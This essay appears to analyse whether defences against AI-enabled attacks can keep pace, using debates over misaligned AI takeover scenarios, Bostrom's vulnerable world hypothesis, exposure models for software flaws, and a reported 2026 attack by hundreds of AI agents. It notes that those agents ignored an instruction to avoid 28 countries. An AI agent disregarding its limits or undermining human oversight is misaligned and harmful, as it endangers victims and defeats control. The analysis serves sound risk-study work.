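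One trustworthy system makes a large difference in this story, even though it isn't strong enough to win outright. The story assumes that alignment is slightly easier than in "AI 2027" and that the American government is more competent. Its author also considers a version that ends in world war plausible. The peace holds at first because inspectors can check what large computers are doing. According to a footnote, the inspections work only because people had already invested in the necessary hardware.

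### Whether people would prepare in time

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that people make such investments. He had not yet read Buterin's essay, but he asked those who expect defensive AI to stay ahead why, when some chatbot users developed delusions, nobody had first built an AI that could talk them out of it. He adds that even Covid-19 did not lead governments to shut down risky virus research, let alone invest heavily in fast defenses.

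The record is a little better than that. Cryptographers had post-quantum standards ready early, though most organizations have yet to adopt them. Designing a defense seems easier than getting everyone to install it.

Preparation matters even more against misaligned AI than against terrorists, because it also answers part of Demski's objection. A superhuman AI cannot have sabotaged the design of a respirator that was in a warehouse before the AI existed. It could still choose an attack that respirators don't stop, and Demski expects it to find a better plan than any people can foresee.

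Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of the scenario, starting with defenses that people could begin building in 2025 and ending around 2035 with the misaligned systems still unable to take over. He predicted that Buterin would have trouble making the dates work. For example, people might not be able to build good enough AI advisers until 2028, when OpenBrain's AI might already be undermining anyone who tried.

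### Slowing down to make room for defense

Buterin and Kokotajlo both want superintelligence to arrive later. In his 2025 essay, Buterin wrote that it would be less risky in ten years than in three, and less risky still in 30. He favored a treaty on the most advanced hardware, with no exemption for armed forces. Kokotajlo agreed that relying on a single dominant AI is dangerous and that blanket hostility to open-source AI becomes riskier if defense is possible. But he put more hope in international regulation, which he thought could work even if attackers generally have the advantage.

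In July 2026 his organization, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a detailed proposal of this kind. It describes a "Plan A" in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would also spread power across more companies and countries and force AI companies to be more transparent. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* adds that the two governments would jointly control the supply of AI chips and audit data centers. A small fraction of the gains from rapid economic growth would pay for defensive acceleration. Since the plan assumes explosive growth, that fraction could be far more than governments spend on defenses now.

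Plan A is closer to Buterin's position than to Plan C, the race for a lead that he criticized in November, but it still treats defense as a supplement to controlling the most powerful systems. Kokotajlo explained the urgency in a July interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), saying superintelligence was probably only a few years away.

Davidson worries that under the plan, chips would pile up during the slowdown, so that if the deal collapsed, someone could use them all at once and leap ahead. Part of the plan's response is a threat of mutual destruction, in which each side could wreck the other's computing power. The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds the scenario implausible because he doesn't believe superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. If Lee is right, ordinary defenses have a much better chance than Kokotajlo thinks.

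Shapira (2026) takes the opposite view in *Will AI actually destroy humanity*. He expects the first superintelligent systems to be misaligned, and says that even with an aligned one "the equilibrium is lethal". On that view, a trustworthy AI would not be enough to make Buterin's strategy work. Buterin has also defended careful acceleration against Guillaume Verdon, who wants to develop AI as quickly as possible, in the a16z crypto show's 2026 debate *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*.

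According to Mowshowitz, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects people who work with AI systems on alignment to settle on wrong answers and then press ahead, a problem that extra time alone would not solve. Soares would prefer to shut down superintelligence development completely, and values Plan A mainly because it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to do so. The plan's authors sympathize but think a complete shutdown would be unstable and hard to win support for.

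## Whether defenses keep pace when capabilities spread freely

Even if every AI system stays loyal to its user, defenses against misuse are harder to spread than the capabilities they guard against. A million people can download an open-weight model at almost no cost, and each copy is as capable as the original. But somebody has to pay for, install and maintain a defense in each of the millions of places that need it. Critics of resilience are right that for some kinds of attack, defenders will fall further behind each time a dangerous capability spreads, though they are probably wrong to expect this for others.

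### More attempts against the same defenses

When a capability spreads, more people can try to use it. Suppose defenses stop each attempt with probability s, and the attempts are independent. The chance that all n attempts fail is

sⁿ

Defenses that stop 99% of attempts have a 90% chance of stopping all of 10 attempts, but only a 37% chance of stopping all of 100. For the chance to stay at 90%, the failure rate has to fall as fast as the number of attempts rises, so against 1,000 attempts the defenses would have to stop 99.99%.

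Defenses that fail 1% of the time can be good enough for a bank, which loses some money and carries on, but stopping 99 of 100 engineered pandemics would still leave the world with one pandemic.

The same arithmetic also weakens the case for restricting access. If ten developers can each build a dangerous model, and each independently has a 90% chance of keeping its weights private, the chance that all ten succeed is about 35%. The objection shows that defenses may fail, but it doesn't follow that restricting access would work better.

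### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* makes the most general version of the objection. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (harmful or mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't uninvent a technology, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black ball by luck rather than care.

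An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had instead found a way to make one from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have kept the method secret for long, because scientists elsewhere would have rediscovered it. They also could not have confiscated every piece of glass. In the more hopeful version, people abandon the cities and live under constant surveillance.

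Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent individuals from doing things that almost everyone opposes, and countries can't reliably solve global problems together. People's motives also vary, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade.

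The more harm an attack does, the harder it can be to carry out and still threaten civilization. Bostrom thinks most cities might escape destruction if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb. If the same team could make a pathogen in that year that killed billions after a single release, he thinks civilization would probably end within a few years.

Reducing the number of would-be attackers lowers the risk less than proportionally. If one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, there are about 8,000 of them. Bostrom suggests that halving their number might reduce the risk from such technologies by only 5–10%, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization. Suppose the number needed is between 1 and 10,000, with each tenfold step equally likely. Halving the number of attackers from 10,000 to 5,000 covers only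 0.3 of the four steps, so it cuts the risk by 7.5%.

The same arithmetic applies to defenses. A defense that stopped nine in ten attacks would cover one of the four steps and remove a quarter of the risk of devastation. It could still save many lives in smaller attacks, but removing most of the risk of devastation would take several strong defenses together.

Bostrom thinks it unreasonable to be confident that the urn contains no black ball, though he doesn't claim to know that it contains one. He also accepts that a period of vulnerability can end once protection becomes affordable. At first, only specialists in certain laboratories might be able to use a new weapon, and screening the people who work there more closely could allow a few years to prepare other measures. He recommends differential technology development for similar reasons, but says it can't solve the problem alone if protection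 stays much harder than destruction.

Bostrom's general solution is stronger global governance and policing that could intercept almost anyone preparing mass destruction. He illustrates the policing with a "freedom tag" that records its wearer's surroundings. At $140 per person per year, a price he thinks may soon be realistic, tagging 8 billion people would cost about $1.1 trillion a year. He sets aside most of the arguments against such a system and doesn't say that, all things considered, the world should build it. He considers censoring dangerous information a stopgap at best, so his paper offers little support for permanently denying access.

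The vulnerable world hypothesis concerns what technologies humanity might discover, so it can't settle whether defenses will keep pace with a particular one. Answering that question requires comparing what attackers and defenders each gain as their tools improve.

### Why flaws might run out

The standard comparison is a border wall, from *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019), which examines what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. If the wall covers only half the border, an invader can walk around it, so the second half is worth far more than the first. France had a gap of this kind in 1940 because it had not extended the Maginot Line along the Belgian border, partly to save money.

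Software flaws can work the same way. An attacker most wants a "zero day", a flaw that the defenders don't know about. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that a system has a fixed number of flaws and that each side finds some of them at random. If there are ten flaws and each side finds x of them, the expected number of zero days is

x × (10 − x) / 10

Suppose a system has ten flaws, and attackers and defenders each independently find the same number of them at random. The average number of flaws that attackers find and defenders miss is 0.9 when each side finds one, 2.5 when each finds five, 0.9 again when each finds nine, and zero when each finds all ten. At first the two sides rarely find the same flaw, so better tools mostly help attackers. Later, defenders have found nearly every flaw, so attackers have few left to use.

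Growth first favors offense and then defense whenever four conditions hold: a fully defended point is safe, defenders have the resources to fully defend every point, attackers can exploit the gaps until defenders do so, and an attack that fails at every point fails overall.

Missile defense probably doesn't meet these conditions, because interceptors sometimes miss and a ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of them. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting its target and there is one for each missile, two missiles in ten get through on average. If both sides have ten times as many, 20 in 100 get through. The defender therefore ends up worse off as both sides increase their spending equally.

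Garfinkel and Dafoe thought it was unclear whether automated bug-finding would favor attack or defense in the short term. In the long run, they expected it to decisively favor defense if tools could find most of a system's flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones. They left attacks with pathogens to future work.

### Finding a flaw and fixing it everywhere

In this model, a flaw becomes harmless as soon as defenders know about it. Project Glasswing showed that this is far from true. A more realistic model also needs to include how many systems have the fix.

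For illustration, suppose attackers find a share a of all flaws, defenders independently find a share d, and fixes for the flaws defenders know about reach a share u of systems. Exposure is the chance that attackers know about a given flaw and a given system hasn't been fixed:

a × (1 − d × u)

If attackers and defenders each independently find 10% of flaws, and fixes for the flaws defenders find reach 60% of systems, exposure is 0.094. Exposure here means the chance that attackers have found a given flaw and a given system has no fix for it. If better AI lets each side find 90% of flaws, exposure rises to 0.41, and fixes would have to reach about 99.5% of systems to bring it back to 0.094.

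| Share of flaws each side finds | Fixes reach 26% of systems | Fixes reach 60% | Fixes reach 95% | Fixes reach 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.097 | 0.094 | 0.091 | 0.090 |
| 50% | 0.435 | 0.350 | 0.263 | 0.250 |
| 90% | 0.689 | 0.414 | 0.131 | 0.090 |
| 100% | 0.740 | 0.400 | 0.050 | 0 |

The last column reproduces Garfinkel and Dafoe's result. In the other columns, better tools start to favor defenders later, when each side finds a share 1/(2u) of the flaws. If fixes reach half of all systems or fewer, better tools favor attackers until both sides have found every flaw. Exposure is then 1 − u, the share of systems without the fix.

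The 26% column is based on a survey of 13,000 organizations reported in Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). They had fully repaired only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of flaws that attackers are known to use, down from 38% the year before. The median time to finish a repair rose from 32 days to 43. The 26% figure is only a rough guide to u, because an organization that hasn't finished a repair may have fixed most of its machines.

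The data end in October 2025, before the recent jump in AI hacking, so AI isn't the main reason for the decline. Verizon blames the growing number of flaws. Qualys, a security company that supplied more than a billion repair records, says in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) that defenders are working harder than ever and still falling behind.

Organizations' defenses also vary widely around the average. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, distinguish big technology companies from "trailing-edge" organizations that run old software with few security staff. Only 32% of British businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40% used two-factor authentication. Murphy and Stone argue that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result is little reassurance for trailing-edge organizations, because it assumes that defenders invest as the threat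 grows. Most of these organizations spend more only after an attack.

Small firms that neglected security could reasonably hope that nobody would attack them, because skilled attackers were scarce and there were far more vulnerable companies than they could exploit. AI weakens that protection by reducing the effort each additional attack takes.

*The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) recounts an attack investigated by the security company GreyNoise. On August 31, 2026, one person directed a few hundred AI agents, running on a cheap open-weight model, at two flaws in print-management software. Details of the flaws had become public four days earlier. In under four hours, the agents built a test laboratory, wrote the attack code, obtained a list of targets and broke into the first victim. They eventually compromised 395 organizations in 48 countries, and half of the victims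 were schools.

The attacker didn't have to discover either flaw. If attackers can learn every flaw that defenders announce, exposure becomes

a × (1 − d) + d × (1 − u)

If fixes reach 60% of systems, exposure is 0.13 when each side finds 10% of flaws and 0.45 when each finds 90%. At the higher rate, most of the exposure comes from flaws that defenders discovered.

Delay may matter more than these formulas suggest. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models the attackers targeting an unpatched flaw as a growing population, in which new attackers arrive faster when more are already active. If the number of attackers doubled every week, it would roughly triple in the 11 days that organizations added to their median repair time. The paper concludes that defensive AI has to improve both discovery and patching enough to stay ahead of this growth.

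### Preventing new flaws

Prevention removes flaws before either side can find them. In the illustration, if each side finds 90% of the remaining flaws and fixes still reach 60% of systems, preventing 77% of all flaws would bring exposure back to 0.094. Preventing that many with memory-safe languages and proofs would be hard, but it may be easier than getting every operator to install every patch.

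This works only if the safer software reaches the organizations that don't install patches. If 60% of systems get both the fixes and the safer software, and the other 40% get neither, even perfect prevention lowers exposure only from 0.41 to 0.36. A school with a ten-year-old server gains nothing from a better programming language until it replaces the server. Safer software therefore helps most when it comes with equipment that people replace anyway, such as phones.

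Prevention also determines whether flaws can run out. Garfinkel and Dafoe assumed that programmers added no new ones during the period they studied. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) drops this assumption. In its model, faster discovery first produces a surge of known flaws that need repair. The stock of undiscovered flaws then shrinks until people find flaws only as fast as programmers add them. After that, the repair teams' workload depends on how quickly programmers add new flaws, however fast AI can search.

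Suppose AI reveals 10,000 old flaws at once, programmers add 100 new ones a month that AI finds immediately, and maintainers can repair 150 a month.

| Change | Time to clear the backlog |
|---|---|
| None | 200 months |
| Half as many new flaws | 100 months |
| Twice the repair capacity | 50 months |
| Both | 40 months |

If programmers added 150 or more flaws a month, maintainers would never clear the backlog without more capacity. This could happen, since AI is also helping people write much more software.

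Faghani simulated a network of 260 connected systems in which AI found flaws eight times as fast as before. Doubling repair capacity left a risk score of 0.66, weakening the connections between systems by 60% left 0.83, and doing both left 0.62. The abstract says that weakening connections can work better than faster repair in networks with a few central hubs, but in this simulation of such a network, faster repair reduced risk much more. Faghani assumed the parameters rather than measuring them at real companies, so the general point about workload is more useful than the scores.

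One repair can also remove many flaws. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) groups related attacks into regions that share an underlying weakness, and a good repair clears the whole region. If 1,000 attacks fall into 50 such regions, defenders need 50 repairs instead of 1,000, and only one discovery in each region. If a round of searching has a 50% chance of making that discovery and the resulting repair works 80% of the time, the chance of clearing the region is 40% per round and 92% after five rounds.

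The simplest repair of this kind is to delete code that few people need. Most servers run the Linux operating system. According to TechSpot, its maintainers removed a batch of old drivers in 2026, along with all the code for ISDN, an obsolete telephone standard. The deleted code contained dozens of known flaws. Linux still has about 40 million lines of code, and thousands of flaws probably remain.

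### When both sides find the same flaws

The exposure model assumes that attackers and defenders search for flaws independently. If they use similar AI models, they may find the same ones, which would help defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected automated tools to have this effect but had no data on its size.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that different people often find the same software flaw. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for Linux, said that reports had risen from two or three a week to between five and ten a day in about two years (quoted in Willison 2026). Most were now correct, and duplicate reports, which had never happened before, arrived daily. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a mailing-list discussion, the Linux maintainer Greg KH (2026) wrote that different groups were reporting the same flaw within the few days it took to adopt a fix. In the same discussion,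 Bagnall (2026) estimated that Samba, a file-sharing program, received more than one report for perhaps a third of its valid security bugs.

In the illustration, complete overlap would mean that defenders knew about every flaw attackers had found. If each side found 90% of flaws and fixes reached 60% of systems, complete overlap would reduce exposure only from 0.41 to 0.36, because 40% of systems would still lack the fixes. Exposure would fall to zero if fixes also reached every system.

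Overlap also makes secrecy less useful. In a message quoted in Greg KH's reply, Jacob Bachmeyer advised developers to treat any flaw that an AI model finds as already public, since someone else can ask a similar model a similar question. Maintainers would then have days to prepare a fix instead of the usual 90. Bagnall answers that developers should still coordinate the release of fixes, because AI makes it easy to work out an attack from a patch, and users of every affected product need to install the fix at about the same time.

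Similar AI models tend to look for flaws in similar places, so duplicate reports may show only that the models find the same easy flaws, not that few flaws remain. If two people searched independently, each found 300 flaws and 100 were the same, there would be about 900 flaws in total (300 × 300 / 100). If they used similar models, the same overlap could occur with thousands of harder flaws still left for the next model to find.

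### The precedent of automated bug-finders

Kapoor and Narayanan answer the scaling objection by pointing to free bug-finding programs that ended up helping defenders more than attackers. These include fuzzers, which feed a program varied inputs until it fails, and symbolic execution engines, which use mathematics to find the inputs that lead a program down each possible path.

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan observe that organizations working on defense paid for much of the development of these tools. Because AI models build on them, they consider the change smaller than a comparison with unaided humans suggests. They also recall the computer worms that caused billions of dollars in damage in the early years of the internet. People responded with better browsers, rewards for reporting bugs, automated testing and faster patching,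 without restricting who could own a computer.

Murphy and Stone mention that Google used AI to find a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, in time for developers to fix it before release. Nobody had to install a patch, so in the model's terms, the fix reached every system. This precedent is a good guide to what a capable developer can do before releasing software.

Fuzzing is a weaker guide to what happens after release. A fuzzer produces a list of inputs that crash a program. A skilled person then has to work out whether the crash is exploitable, write the attack code and choose victims. Research cited by Murphy and Stone found that it took about three weeks on average to turn a flaw into a working attack. Fuzzers did not relieve the shortage of people who could do this work, whereas the agents that attacked the print servers did the whole job in an afternoon.

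AI agents also exploit mistakes that fuzzers aren't designed to find. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. People make new mistakes like these every day, so the supply won't run out the way a fixed stock of software flaws might.

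Defenders can't give their agents as much freedom as attackers can. The agents in the print-server attack ignored an instruction to avoid 28 countries, which did the attacker's campaign no apparent harm. A hospital could not accept a defensive agent that ignored a list of machines it must never switch off.

The timing of events in 2026 gives both sides some support. Martin reports that by late September, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months with no comparable rise in attacks. That rise came within weeks. Defenders with early access and their own engineers used the time well, as the fuzzer precedent would suggest, but many other organizations were still exposed when cheap open-weight models caught up. Kapoor and Narayanan had expected trouble for these organizations. Their fuzzer precedent shows that free access can end up favoring defenders, but only if someone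 does the testing and repairs.

### Comparing the cases

Whether defenses keep pace depends on several things besides the number of flaws. The table compares six defenses, using the evidence from earlier sections.

| Defense | Time to deploy | Coverage needed | If one attack succeeds | Can attackers adapt? | Does better AI speed the slowest step? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches for a browser that updates itself | Days to weeks | Nearly every device | Most victims recover | Yes, by finding another flaw | Yes, if AI can write and test reliable fixes |
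| Security upgrades for an old water plant | Months to years | Every plant within attackers' reach | Local harm, possibly deaths | Yes, for example with a stolen password | Little, because staff have to interrupt service |
| New encryption | Years | Both ends of every connection | Stolen secrets stay stolen | Only by breaking the new method or finding users of the old one | Partly; AI can rewrite code but not replace chips |
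| DNA order screening | Months for software, years for laws | Nearly every supplier | Possibly a pandemic | Yes, by disguising or dividing orders | Partly; AI can check orders but not pass laws |
| Air filters and respirators | Years | Enough people to make an epidemic shrink | Few infections if coverage is high, a pandemic if not | With difficulty, by choosing a disease that isn't airborne | Little, because factories and installers set the pace |
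| A vaccine for a new pathogen | Months to years | Most people at risk | The first wave spreads unchecked | Yes, by altering the pathogen | Little, because trials and production take most of the time |

AI speeds up searching and design for every defense in the table, but those steps are the slowest only for software that updates itself. The scaling objection is strongest for the other defenses, because a better model gives attackers new options immediately while defenders must still wait for a law, a factory or a maintenance crew.

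Defenders have less need to stop every attack when victims can recover. In Verizon's data, 69% of ransomware victims did not pay, so a successful break-in often earns the attacker no ransom. Most cyberattacks therefore cause continuing losses that a society can reduce over time. An attack that disabled hundreds of power or water systems at once would be harder to recover from, because the engineers and spare parts that normally help one utility would be needed everywhere.

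### Pathogens and the threshold for an epidemic

A single successful biological attack could be catastrophic, but an epidemic shrinks once each infected person infects fewer than one other on average, which protects even people who have no equipment. Computer security mostly lacks this advantage, because an unpatched computer is vulnerable even if all the others have the fix. If each infected person would normally infect three others, defenders must block slightly more than two-thirds of transmission, a far lower threshold than the 99.5% in the software illustration. The epidemic still grows until defenses reach that level, so governments have to pay for much of the equipment before they see most of the benefit.

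Garfinkel and Dafoe's conditions help distinguish between biological defenses. Vaccines designed for one pathogen resemble missile interceptors, since each new threat needs a new response and attackers can keep producing threats. Ten times as many engineered viruses would require roughly ten times as many vaccines, and some would come too late. Clean air is more like the wall along the border. People share air in a limited number of indoor spaces, and a filter that works against one airborne virus works against the next. If a society installed filters in enough of those spaces, further advances in designing airborne viruses would help attackers much less.

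No country is close to protecting enough buildings and workers in this way, and the spread of AI models doesn't bring that closer, because the obstacles are money, factories and installation. A free copy of the best biology model would help a vaccine laboratory, but it would not supply nurses with respirators. Until enough protection is in place, Bostrom's worry about a single release remains serious.
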